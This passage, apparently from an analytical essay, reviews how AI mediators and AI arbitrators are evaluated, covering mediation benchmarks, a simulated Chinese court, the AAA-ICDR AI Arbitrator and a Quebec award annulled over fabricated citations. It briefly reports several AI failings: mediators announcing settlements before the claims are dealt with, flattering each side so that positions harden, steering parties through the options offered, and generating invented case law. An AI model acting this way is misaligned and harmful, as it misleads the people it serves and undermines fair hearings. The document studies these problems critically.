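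Even a perfect intelligence rating would measure only a mediator's skill, not its impartiality. A mediator could be very good at calming a tenant and do it entirely for the landlord's benefit. Liu and colleagues list preferential treatment of some participants as a problem for future work.

ProMediate also shows why a comparison without a mediator matters. When the simulated parties tended to avoid conflict, consensus rose by 17.5 percentage points with no mediator, 14.3 with a basic one and 13.3 with a more sophisticated one.

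### A refund, two reviews and an apology

Hale and Gratch's experiment is useful because the human participants had money at stake. They asked 164 people to play an online seller whose customer says the wrong basketball jersey arrived. The customer wants a refund, the seller says the customer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o played every customer. Sellers divided 100 points among the issues beforehand and could earn up to $3 extra by getting what they had said they wanted. If either side walked away, the seller got no bonus.

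Some sellers had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had another recruit with no training in mediation, and some had nobody.

| | AI mediator | No mediator | Novice human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Ended without agreement | 47.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| Seller's negative emotion, before and after an intervention | 0.24 to 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change |
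| Share of opportunities the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | 0.38 | – | 0.07 |

The differences in how often talks failed were not statistically significant (p = 0.53). Compared with the novices, the AI could plausibly have had any effect from reducing the failure rate by 30 percentage points to increasing it by 8. Someone who looked only at agreement rates would learn little from the experiment.

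The evidence on emotion is stronger, though less solid than it looks. Hale and Gratch had GPT-4.1 rate the sellers' messages for anger, fear and sadness, added these ratings together, and then checked the model's ratings against people's. Agreement was moderate for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but almost absent for fear (0.03), so part of the combined score may be meaningless. For anger alone, the difference between the conditions fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

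Calmer messages are also ambiguous evidence of good treatment, because the seller may have felt understood or may have given up complaining. Hale and Gratch cite a survey by Kathy Douglas and Clare Coburn in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely. A mediator who did that might score badly on this measure for a while.

The mediators differed most clearly in what they proposed. The novices tended to say that both sides would have to compromise, while the AI offered specific packages, such as a short apology from the customer in return for a corrected review and 20 per cent store credit. These packages seem to have helped when the two sides cared about different things. In those disputes, the parties gained more in total with the AI than with the novices, although the result was marginal (p = 0.056). The unwritten reference in the deposit case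 is an opportunity for the same kind of trade.

Proposing terms raises a question about self-determination, the principle that the parties decide whether to settle and on what terms. Hale and Gratch say their AI resembles an "evaluative" mediator, who suggests solutions as well as helping people talk. They warn that an AI mediator must not impose a solution. Their AI could not do so, and 26 of its 55 disputes ended with someone walking away.

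A mediator can still influence the result by choosing which options to mention. In one message, the AI asked the parties to choose between the store credit package and a full refund on return of the jersey. Both options cost the seller money, although sellers on average cared most about avoiding a refund. A seller could have suggested an offer with no money in it, but people who are tired of arguing often pick from the choices in front of them. The risk is greater for someone who doesn't know what a court would award.

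Counting trade-offs can't show whether the parties remained in control. An evaluator could instead count how often they changed or rejected a package, and check whether the mediator then dropped it or proposed it again in new words. The evaluator could also check whether the mediator had first asked for the parties' own ideas. The AI did fairly well on this, asking for clarification and for the parties' positions more often than the novices did.

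### When giving way counts as progress

Wei and colleagues object to judging a mediation only by how it ends. They noticed that models sometimes took a "short-cut resolution", in which the mediator announces an agreement before dealing with everyone's claims. To detect this, ProMediConv labels each statement by a party with one of four states:

1. The party denies all responsibility or refuses to discuss the problem.
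2. The party admits some facts but won't accept full responsibility.
3. The party accepts mediation and argues about the details.
4. The party explicitly accepts the resolution.

The benchmark's main new metric, Mean Attribute Difference or MAD, is the average number of states each party moves up:

MAD = (1/N) Σₖ [(1/Pₖ) Σᵢ (final state − initial state)],

where N is the number of cases and Pₖ the number of parties in case k. If the landlord and tenant both start at 1 and finish at 4, the case scores (3 + 3) / 2 = 3. If the tenant gets only as far as 3, it scores 2.5. Although the labels follow the conversation turn by turn, the score depends only on each party's first and last state.

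MAD measures something that a count of settlements does not. A system the researchers trained themselves settled the most cases, 91 per cent, but three other set-ups did better on MAD. MAD scores also correlated at 0.74 with experienced mediators' judgments of whether a case was resolved.

Wei and colleagues defend the metric with an example that also shows its main weakness. Mr Li's cats attack Mrs Qiu's dog while she is out walking. She lifts the dog and kicks at the cats, which bite and scratch her legs. In one simulated mediation, she first demands that he pay all her medical costs, then agrees to accept part of them. Both parties move from the bottom state to the top, and the case scores 3. In another, the mediator tells Mr Li that he bears the main responsibility but closes the case without settling what he will pay, and the case scores 1.5.

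Wei and colleagues prefer the first mediation because it deals with the claims more fully, though its agreement doesn't name an amount either. Mrs Qiu kicked the cats, so perhaps she should have borne some of the cost. But someone bitten for no reason who made the same demand would start in the same state, and the mediator would get the same points when they gave it up. Likewise, a tenant who insists on the whole deposit adds three points whether they end up accepting $1,200 or $200.

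A mediator can move people from refusal to acceptance by explaining the law, flattering them, wearing them down or frightening them. MAD measures how much influence the mediator had, but not what kind. An evaluator can't judge fairness from how parties shift without knowing which way they ought to move. One test would use some simulated tenants who expect far too little from a hearing and others who expect far too much. A mediator that informs people should raise the first group's expectations and lower the second's, while one that only pushes for a signed agreement will probably lower everyone's.

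CC-Mediation measures influence even more directly, because its mediators try to change one speaker's attitude. It uses a six-stage scale from intercultural psychology that runs from failing to notice cultural differences to being comfortable in several cultures. In one example, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore argue about what makes a good neighbour, and the mediator points out that both want a pleasant place to live.

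An LLM judge estimates the speaker's stage after each turn, and Lee and colleagues calculate two scores. "Trajectory AUC" is roughly the speaker's average progress over the rest of the conversation. Someone who moves up two stages immediately and stays there scores about 2, while someone who does so halfway through scores about 1. The other score, a signed Wasserstein distance, detects smaller changes by using the judge's probabilities for each stage. If the judge first assigns an 80 per cent probability to the second stage and 20 per cent to the third, and later reverses those figures, the score is +0.6.

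Lee and colleagues warn that a speaker who sounds accepting may only be saving face or avoiding an argument. They say nobody should use the method to engineer compliance or suppress legitimate disagreement. Scoring only one speaker also hides whether the mediator asked as much of the other.

In their results for one model, Gemma-2-9B, interventions at the wrong moment scored 0.986 on average, while those at the right moment scored 0.659. When a mediator spoke too early, the simulation continued without the instruction that was supposed to start the quarrel, so the speakers got along and the mediator was credited for it. SoCRATES reduces this problem by comparing each mediated conversation with the same scenario run without a mediator.

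### One score for a list of principles

Li and colleagues tried to judge the mediator's message itself. They collected 737 Reddit threads containing "flame wars", in which users trade insults over subjects such as religion, parenting and football. For each thread, three language models proposed five to ten principles that a good mediator should follow in that conversation. Another model merged the lists, and three people checked and edited them. An LLM judge then used the principles to give a mediator's message a single score from 1 to 10.

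This method can account for things a formula would leave out. If one user has clearly misquoted the other, one principle can be that the mediator should correct the quotation without humiliating anyone. The list can also include fairness whenever it is relevant to the dispute.

A single score, however, makes the list much less useful. Suppose a message earns 10 on four principles but 2 on a fifth, even-handedness, because it takes one user's side. If the judge averages these scores, the message gets 8.4, about the same as the best models in the study. All 12 models averaged between 7.8 and 8.4, so models with similar scores could have treated the two users very differently. Scoring each principle separately would fix this, especially if a few principles stayed the same for every thread so that evaluators could compare mediators on them.

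Li and colleagues ask models to assess how fair the users' arguments are, which doesn't test whether the mediator treats the users fairly. A mediator could correctly identify every unfair remark and still scold only one of the people who made them.

They also had a small language model predict how the quarrel would continue after the mediator's message. They reported that the simulated users became less abusive but hardly less argumentative. That may be a good result, since people can disagree sharply about religion without insulting each other, and a fair mediator has no reason to stop them from disagreeing.

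The comparison with human mediators is more relevant to voice. The Reddit models wrote longer messages that were harder to read, while the humans asked more questions. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the AI asked more. The set-up may explain the difference, because the Reddit models wrote a single message into a finished thread, where nobody could answer, while the jersey mediators were in a live conversation. An evaluation of single messages can't show whether a mediator listens.

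### Guessing whether someone else is satisfied

AgentMediation has the widest range of measures. It counts a mediation as successful only if every simulated party accepts the result. It also scores satisfaction, consensus and the risk of the dispute going to court, each out of 100, and measures the share of legal provisions chosen by human experts that the mediator cites. Its main model, DeepSeek-V3, cited 30 per cent of those provisions, and 36 per cent when given a legal search tool.

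Using several measures together can expose a bad agreement that consensus and litigation risk alone would miss. In separate AgentMediation experiments, Chen and colleagues made all the parties accommodating, so that each put the other's interests first, or had them all seek a compromise. The accommodating parties reached about the same consensus (75.5 against 75.3) and had a lower risk of going to court (16.8 against 19.3), but they were less satisfied (53.4 against 58.7). The researchers call this "surface-level consensus", meaning that people agree outwardly while keeping their objections to themselves.

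The finding is tentative because the gap in satisfaction shrank to two points when a different model played the parties. It also depends on whether a simulated party's satisfaction is a meaningful measure.

The simulated party is instructed to base that single rating on whether it could express its true concerns, whether the mediation addressed its most important needs, and how far the agreement met its expectations. A tenant who was heard patiently but recovered nothing might give a middling rating, and so might one who recovered the whole deposit from a mediator who never let them speak, so the rating can't distinguish the two cases.

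Chen and colleagues tested the ratings by having three legal experts score satisfaction in 50 simulated cases and other experts score consensus and litigation risk. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If raters would agree 30 per cent of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.344 means they actually agree about 54 per cent of the time.

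| Agreement (Cohen's kappa) | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.344 | 0.529 | 0.613 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the experts | 0.358 | 0.519 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4o with the experts | 0.302 | 0.533 | 0.704 |
| GLM-4-Plus with the experts | 0.229 | 0.541 | 0.681 |
| The three models with one another | 0.41–0.56 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.68–0.77 |

LLM judges and lawyers are evidently both unreliable at rating satisfaction. DeepSeek-V3 appears to match the experts, though the comparison slightly overstates its performance because it uses the majority view of three people, which is steadier than any one person's. The models also agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the experts, so an evaluator who found three LLM judges in agreement might conclude that the ratings were sound when the models only shared the same tendencies.

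Some of the disagreement probably comes from the task. The experts had to guess from a transcript how a disputant felt. Even better judges couldn't have checked their guesses by asking, because the disputant was a language model. With human disputants, the researchers could have compared the guesses with what the disputants said they felt.

Chen and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons of how mediators behave. Legal experts reconstructed the mediation of 20 real disputes, and the simulation produced its own versions. Experts then compared each pair on 18 points. On whether the mediator had declared itself neutral, they preferred the simulation in five pairs and the human version in none. On "fairness awareness" during the discussion, they preferred the human version in five and the simulation in two. The remaining pairs were ties, and the numbers are far too small to establish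 a difference. But the human version had its largest lead on fairness awareness, so it is worth testing whether AI mediators declare their neutrality more reliably than they show it, which would be a problem.

### Asking both parties about the process

Researchers already have a questionnaire that measures the process separately from the result. Jared Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Heng Xu published the Subjective Value Inventory in 2006 to record what people value when they negotiate. Bergen and Kraus describe it as covering the terms of the agreement, people's feelings about their own competence, the fairness of the process, and the relationship with the other side.

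With separate scales, the tenant who was heard but recovered nothing would rate the process high and the terms low, and the tenant who was paid but never heard would do the opposite. Adding the process scale to an experiment such as Hale and Gratch's would be simple. They cite work by Sushrita Rakshit and colleagues that used all four kinds of rating in a similar buyer-seller dispute. The inventory is about negotiation, so an evaluator would have to add questions about the mediator, such as whether it understood each side or pushed anyone to settle.

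So far, even researchers who draw on the inventory have mostly used other parts of it. Bergen and Kraus had 38 students prepare for an argument between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours, 20 with an AI and 18 with a professional mediator. The main survey questions were about trust in the mediator, confidence in the outcome and readiness to negotiate. On a five-point scale, trust rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. The researchers call the results broadly comparable, but with so few students, the experiment could reliably have detected only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

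The ratings also did not capture an effect that could hinder a settlement. After talking to the AI, students considered the disputed issues slightly more important than before (+0.20 on average), while those who had talked to a professional considered them less important (−0.36). The AI affirmed what students said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, nearly twice the professionals' rate. This suggests that it was making students hold more firmly to their positions, as a mediator that flatters each side in private would, yet their trust in it had grown. After the researchers rewrote its instructions, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent.

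A process scale might have missed this too, because people who are told they are right tend to feel heard. Surveying both parties after they have met and reporting their answers separately would reveal more. If the landlord rates the process 7 out of 7 and the tenant rates it 3, the average is 5, the same as if both had rated it 5. Comparing mediators by the lower of the two ratings would make one-sided treatment easier to detect.

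Measuring how fair disputants find the process requires human disputants on both sides. A language model can fill in the questionnaire, but its answers would be a guess about how a person would feel. The sample doesn't need to be enormous. With about 64 people in each condition, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the conditions' average ratings.

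A tenant might happily settle a deposit dispute for $200 without knowing that landlords can't charge for ordinary wear. Satisfaction ratings won't reveal this, so the evaluator also has to compare the settlement with what the tenant could have expected to get at a hearing, and check in the transcript whether the mediator mentioned the rule.

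## How AI adjudicators and arbitrators are evaluated

Researchers usually test an AI adjudicator by giving it documents from decided court cases and checking how often it reaches the same result as the court. This task, called judgment prediction, is easy to score because courts publish many judgments. But it counts the court's decision as correct even when the judge made a mistake.

Suppose judges decide 90 per cent of yes-or-no deposit claims correctly. A system that copied all their decisions would score 100 per cent for agreement with the judges while getting a tenth of the cases wrong. A system that decided 95 per cent of cases correctly, and whose mistakes were independent of the judges', would agree with them 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10), so it would score 14 points lower than the copy despite being more accurate.

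Judges' mistakes can also follow a pattern. If local judges habitually charge tenants for faded paint, a system scores higher if it learns to do the same. Hu and colleagues saw signs of this in Chinese criminal cases, where the models that predicted sentences more accurately were also more biased. Agreement with judges is still useful for catching bad systems, since a system that disagreed with them on half of all simple claims would almost certainly be at fault. Agreement becomes less useful as a system approaches the judges' accuracy.

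### Sentences from a simulated trial

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests both the results and the conduct of a simulated trial. In its system, SimCourt, language models play the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and stenographer in a Chinese criminal case. The trial has five stages, from checking the defendant's identity to hearing a final statement, after which the judge passes sentence. Before the trial, each participant except the stenographer writes a strategy, using tools to search for statutes and similar cases.

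The researchers compared the simulated sentences with the real ones in 200 cases. Their "hit rate" is the share of cases in which the simulated prison term falls within the same statutory range as the real one. Relative error is the average of |P − T| / T, where P is the simulated term and T the real one. If the law allows three to ten years and the judge gave four, a simulated sentence of nine years is a hit, but its relative error is 1.25.

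| System | Hit rate | Relative error | Correct on whether to grant probation | Correct on whether to impose a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b, a small model, with no trial | 84.5% | 1.403 | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3 with no trial | 85.0% | 0.445 | 47.0% | 66.0% |
| SimCourt with the trial removed | 87.0% | 0.413 | 50.5% | 68.0% |
| SimCourt with the strategies removed | 88.0% | 0.424 | 66.0% | 67.5% |
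| Full SimCourt | 88.0% | 0.350 | 73.0% | 83.5% |

Relative error in prison terms is more informative than the hit rate. SimCourt's hit rate was 88 per cent, but Llama-3-8b reached 84.5 per cent with prison terms that were off by 140 per cent on average. SimCourt's relative error was 0.350, so it would typically miss a two-year sentence by about eight months.

Holding the trial added only two hits in 200 cases, but it led the system to get probation right in 45 more cases and fines right in 31 more. The gain on fines can't come from the trial alone, because a trial without written strategies did no better on fines than no trial.

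These gains also don't show that hearing people improves decisions. Zhang and colleagues had a model extract the indictment and evidence from a document the real court wrote after settling the facts, and a legal expert then refined the details. The simulated defendant was another language model working from those papers, so it could tell the judge little that wasn't already in them. The trial may have helped simply by making the model work through the file in stages.

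### Comparing transcripts with real trials

For the second test, the researchers took 20 public trials from a Chinese court website, averaging 37 minutes each, and converted the recordings to text. They ran SimCourt on the same cases. Three experts who had passed China's legal qualification exam then compared the two transcripts of each trial on 30 aspects, based on a guideline widely used by Chinese legal professionals. The table shows the aspects most relevant to fair treatment and the judge's overall performance.

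| Aspect | SimCourt better | Draw | Real trial better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: neutrality and procedural control | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge: awareness of fair trial safeguards | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Judge: impartial verbal interventions | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Judge: keeping cross-examination lawful | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Prosecutor: lawful questioning | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Defence lawyer: awareness of the defendant's rights | 20 | 0 | 0 |
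| Judge: overall performance | 19 | 0 | 1 |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that the simulated judges were more neutral than the real ones. Across all 30 aspects, the experts favored the real trial in only 19 of 600 comparisons. A result this lopsided raises the question of what the experts were responding to.

The experts were probably responding partly to the prose. The researchers shuffled the order of the two transcripts to hide which was real, but the style may have revealed it, because people in a courtroom hesitate and leave sentences unfinished, while a model writes complete ones. In one example, the researchers praise the simulated prosecutor for citing several legal provisions when the real prosecutor cited one, but a real prosecutor has little reason to recite the law at length to a judge who already knows it.

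The researchers also discarded votes for a draw before taking the majority, so either SimCourt or the real trial could win an aspect on one expert's vote when the other two saw no difference. They report high agreement among the experts (a kappa of 0.833), but they calculated it after combining "SimCourt is better" with "draw". The kappa therefore shows that the experts agreed on when the simulation was at least as good as the real trial, but is little evidence that they agreed on when it was better.

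None of the ten judge aspects covers whether the judge took account of what the defendant said. "Neutrality and procedural control" also combines two different qualities, since a judge can control the proceedings well while favouring the prosecution.

One case, which the researchers chose to illustrate SimCourt's weaknesses, reveals more than the averages do. The defendant had allegedly let three people use drugs in his bedroom and had signed a statement admitting guilt. The real judge had the bailiff show the defendant the statement and asked whether he had personally signed it, while the simulated judge asked only whether he had signed voluntarily. The real prosecutor asked whether his earlier statements were true. The simulated prosecutor put the accusation to him as a leading question, and he said yes. After the evidence, the real judge announced that the court had reviewed it and accepted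 it as relevant. The simulated judge said only that both sides had given their views, then closed the stage.

Showing a defendant the confession he supposedly signed protects him from a forged or altered one. If evaluators only ask which of two trials was better, a judge who skipped this step could still win by asking clearer questions. Evaluators should instead check safeguards of this kind against a list of yes-or-no requirements and report each failure separately.

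### Following the steps without hearing the parties

*LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) went further in measuring whether a simulation follows legal procedure. The system simulates a Chinese civil dispute from the first meeting with a lawyer through drafting, trial and appeal. It draws on 75,309 real cases that courts had decided twice, and the experiments used 100 of them. In 18,992 ratings, 217 people with legal backgrounds gave the simulations an average of 8.92 out of 10 for procedural compliance and 8.99 for coherence.

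The raters' criteria included whether the simulation followed civil procedure law, skipped any steps or let participants act outside their roles. They had no real trials to compare it with, so nobody knows whether an ordinary hearing would score above or below 8.92. The simulation also leaves out counterclaims, objections to the court's jurisdiction and failed settlements, which are more likely to require a judge to make difficult procedural choices.

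A separate score for the judge's "role consistency" averaged 8.93. It measures whether the judge behaves as someone in that role would and is easy to tell apart from the lawyers and clients. A judge who always favored landlords without making it obvious might score well on both.

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same simulations 8.00 for procedural adherence and coherence, below the human average of 8.96. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the model's strictness and treat its scores as a conservative lower bound. But the model rated the simulated judges higher than people did, giving them 9.48 for role consistency. Relying on the model would therefore inflate the score of the judge, the participant that matters most in assessing an AI adjudicator.

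Zuo and colleagues also compared the simulated judgments with the real ones. The two were most alike in structure (9.36 out of 10), less alike in the verdict (7.98) and least alike in the laws they cited (7.02). The benchmark the researchers built on this system scores only the lawyers, on skills such as spotting issues and using evidence.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, likewise stage a full civil trial, but they score only the final judgment. They argue that mistakes made earlier should show up there. An LLM judge compares the simulated judgment with the real one on five points, and the total is

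The overall score, S, is a weighted sum of five components, with weights of 0.35 for the conclusion, 0.25 for amounts, 0.20 for liability, 0.10 for legal basis, and 0.10 for the handling of multiple parties or claims.

Their assumption is reasonable for mistakes that change the result. It fails when a judge refuses to let the tenant answer the claim about the burned counter and the tenant had no good answer, because the judgment and the score would be the same either way.

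Staging the trial raised the total over 100 cases only from 5.11 to 5.19 with one model as judge, but from 4.68 to 5.03 and from 4.98 to 5.31 with two others. The researchers then changed one condition at a time in 30 of the cases.

| Condition | Total score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.47 |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 |
| Evidence in a different order | 5.09 |
| Highly empathetic judge | 4.91 |
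| Impatient judge | 4.66 |
| Judge under pressure to close cases | 4.89 |

With so few cases and no margins of error, some of these differences may be chance. The researchers plausibly suggest that a stronger plaintiff helps by making the claims and remedies clearer. But someone who chose between set-ups by this score would give the plaintiff the better advocate, which would not be neutral.

The empathetic judge's score is also hard to interpret. Its judgments were further from the real ones, but the parties might have found it much easier to talk to, and the experiment can't show whether they did. The impatient judge did even worse. This fits the idea that cutting people short makes judgments less accurate, although the parties in this experiment were language models.

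All these simulations can reproduce the steps of a hearing without its purpose, which is to let the judge learn something from the parties and respond to it. In the deposit case, a simulated judge might ask the tenant for evidence, invite the landlord to object, let both make closing statements and then copy the figure from the landlord's invoice. The transcript would still include every step. A judge can learn from the parties only if they know something the judge doesn't.

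An evaluator could build this into a simulation by giving the tenant a fact that isn't in the judge's file. Suppose a plumber sent by the landlord burned the counter, and the simulated tenant will mention him only if asked who else used the kitchen. Over 50 such cases, the evaluator would count how often the judge elicits the fact and how often the award then changes. If the judge elicits it in 30 cases and corrects the award in 24 of them, the hearing has led to a corrected award 48 per cent of the time. The two counts would also show whether the judge fails to ask the right questions or ignores the answers.

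### The AI Arbitrator in use

The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator handles only construction disputes decided on documents, so it has almost none of a trial's steps. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. Both sides must agree to use it, or the case goes through ordinary arbitration.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the tool's official page, describes the process roughly as follows.

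| Stage | What the system produces | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| After the parties submit their arguments and documents | Summaries of the claims, exhibits and law | The parties, who can correct them |
| Before the case goes to the arbitrator | An overview of the case, the positions and the key issues, with a timeline | The parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator |
| During the arbitrator's review | Further summaries of the key issues, then an analysis of each | The arbitrator |
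| At the end | A draft award | The arbitrator, who revises and issues it |

The parties have a say in the information the system uses about their case, but they see neither its analysis nor the draft award. A builder might confirm that the summary describes a delay claim accurately, then lose because the analysis was wrong about why the delay mattered. At an oral hearing, the arbitrator's questions might have revealed the error in time. The association could give parties a similar chance to catch errors by letting them respond to the analysis of the issues before the system drafts an award. That would take longer, and each side would probably use it to reargue the whole case.

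The American Arbitration Association tests accuracy much as the researchers do. Its *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), slides for a United Nations trade law meeting, describes checking the system against completed cases before launch, with "human parity" as the benchmark, but doesn't give the results. According to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the developers trained the system on arbitrators' reasoning in earlier construction cases. The system may therefore have picked up those arbitrators' habitual mistakes, which would count as correct in the test.

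### Savings and feeling heard

The American Arbitration Association says that its AI arbitrator also improves the process. In the association's December 2025 podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, chief executive Bridget McCormack cites research on the fair process effect. The system tells each party what it has understood and asks, "Did I get it right?" McCormack calls this a game changer and thinks courts have too many cases to offer it.

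It is a good idea, and few judges do anything like it. But the tool had only just launched when McCormack said this, so there was hardly any experience with it. Also, a party who answers "yes" confirms only that the summary is accurate, not that the argument will influence the decision.

The association's page on the tool advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and a resolution 20 to 25 per cent sooner. It also lists five industry awards and a nomination, but does not give the number of cases decided or any ratings from parties.

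According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The claimed savings were already circulating by then, so they didn't come from finished cases. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributes them to "early testing".

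The figures for speed don't quite match, either. *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports the association's statement that a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That is a reduction of 50 per cent at the low ends of the ranges and 40 per cent at the high ends, about twice the advertised reduction. Quinn Emanuel say the savings start at 20 to 25 per cent, which may explain the difference.

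The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that these numbers aren't enough. "A faster process is not better if parties do not trust it," it wrote in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* in June 2026. The association could learn a good deal about the process from records the system presumably already keeps. For example, it could publish how often parties correct a summary and how often a correction that the system first missed later affects the award.

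The podcast's co-host, Zach Abramowitz, predicted that losing parties will appeal AI-led decisions less often than ordinary ones. The association's chief operating officer, Frank Rossi, expects no difference. Testing the prediction would take a long time. If parties challenged 5 per cent of ordinary awards and 2.5 per cent of AI-assisted ones, researchers would need about 900 cases of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Rossi estimates that the association handles hundreds of documents-only construction cases a year, and he doubted that anyone wanted to be the first to use the tool.

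Even then, the comparison would be unfair, because people who agree to AI-assisted arbitration are probably more willing to accept its result. A better experiment would randomly assign pairs of parties who are open to either process. The association could offer a discount for taking part.

Some online tribunals, such as British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, survey participants about whether they were treated fairly. Human members decide that tribunal's cases, which include small claims and disputes in apartment buildings, so even an excellent rating would be only a rough guide to what an AI arbitrator could achieve. An arbitration provider could easily ask the same question, but the result could be skewed if winners and losers replied at different rates. Suppose 500 winners and 500 losers use a service, and 90 per cent of the winners but only 40 per cent of the losers think it was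 fair. The true average is 65 per cent. If 40 per cent of winners and 20 per cent of losers answer the survey, it will report 73 per cent.

### An award annulled in Quebec

Courts can assess a process without measuring how participants felt about it. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator appeared to have left part of the decision to AI. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

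Osman, the operator of a care home, wanted about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for a period when it had beds available but the public health authority sent no residents. The authority refused in 2021. The contract gave Osman or its association 90 days to object formally, and the association took almost three years. The arbitrator, whom the parties had chosen from a list of ten, heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim as too late.

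Osman and the association first argued that the arbitrator had been wrong about the law, because Quebec doesn't let a contract change the time limit for suing. The Quebec Superior Court rejected this argument, holding that even a mistake of law was no reason to annul an award and that higher courts had already accepted similar notice requirements.

The parties challenging the award won on procedural grounds. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the only authorities the arbitrator had added to those the parties supplied were legal writings and judgments that either didn't exist or were about something else. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably given up part of his role as decision-maker, and told the parties to choose a new one.

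This award might well have counted as correct under a benchmark based on results, and checking the hearing against a list of steps would have turned up few problems. The parties had even withdrawn a complaint that the arbitrator had denied them the right to be heard. The defect arose after the hearing. Barry Sookman (2026), a lawyer, connects it to the maxim that whoever decides must hear, because a litigant is truly heard only by the person who will decide the case. If a program decided this case, the parties' half-day in front of the arbitrator gave them much less of a hearing than they thought.

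Sheehan also gave a reason based on the quality of decisions, quoting an appeal court's observation that judges often discover a first impression was wrong when they try to write down the reasons for it. An arbitrator who has a model write the reasons loses that chance to notice a mistake, and a judge in Shenzhen may lose it too.

The court also considered the outcome, because in Quebec a minor irregularity that couldn't have affected the result isn't enough to annul an award. Sheehan thought this irregularity was serious because the invented cases were central to the reasoning, and the arbitrator might have reconsidered if he had checked them. This was plausible, since an arbitrator in another dispute had reached a different result on the same question.

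Sheehan also said that arbitrators may use AI for some tasks, and he compared this to the help they get from researchers, clerks and translators. The objection was that the parties had chosen this arbitrator to decide and apparently got something else. Arbitration Matters infers that parties who knowingly agree to an AI-assisted decision, as in the American scheme, would have very little room to annul it on this ground. Their consent answers the complaint that someone changed the agreed procedure, but it doesn't make the procedure a good one.

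### Detecting delegation without fake citations

Invented citations revealed that the arbitrator in the Quebec dispute had relied on AI. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Simson (2026) asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious errors. A model that cited only real cases could have decided the dispute just as completely, and the award would have looked fine. Checking citations will therefore catch fewer cases of delegation as models improve.

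A provider could measure how much its arbitrators rely on drafts by having them, in a random tenth of cases, record a provisional result before they see the system's analysis. If those results match the draft 80 per cent of the time, but final awards match it 97 per cent of the time when arbitrators see the analysis first, the system is probably changing the result in about 17 cases out of every 100. That could be an improvement if the analysis helps arbitrators notice points they would have missed. Independent lawyers would have to read the cases where the provisional result and the draft differ and decide which was better. Whatever they decide, the provider would know whether its arbitrators were making the decisions or mostly approving the system's drafts, which is the worry behind human-washing.

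An award like the one in Quebec may be harder to challenge in the United States. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that US courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that a fake citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. In an early case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute. A federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction, without deciding whether such use would be grounds to overturn the award.

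### Rules about what a machine may do

Some authorities have tried to prevent the problem rather than leave the losing party to discover it. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports on new guidelines for the province's judges, issued after the press reported that a Quebec judge's decision had also cited fake cases.

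*What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) explains that the guidelines allow judges to use AI to correct, rephrase or translate what they have already written, and to find information in a defined set of sources. Judges may not use it to assess evidence, decide the result or draft the reasons. The Shenzhen system routinely drafts reasons, so the two court systems disagree about whether writing them is part of judging.

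A ban on certain tasks is hard to check, for the reason Simson gives. The European Union's AI Act relies more on documentation and testing. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also covers systems with a similar role in alternative dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitration tool that drafts binding awards would probably be high-risk, but software that only removes names from judgments would not.

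The high-risk rules require systems to keep automatic logs, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and allow effective human oversight. The people who oversee a system must understand its limits and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Logs could be especially useful in disputes because they would show if an arbitrator had a 400-page file open for only one minute before signing. The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

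The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions about them, but not a right to a hearing. If a platform kept perfect logs of a system that never showed the tenant the landlord's photographs, the tenant would have to rely on other law to object.

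## Can process fairness be specified and trained?

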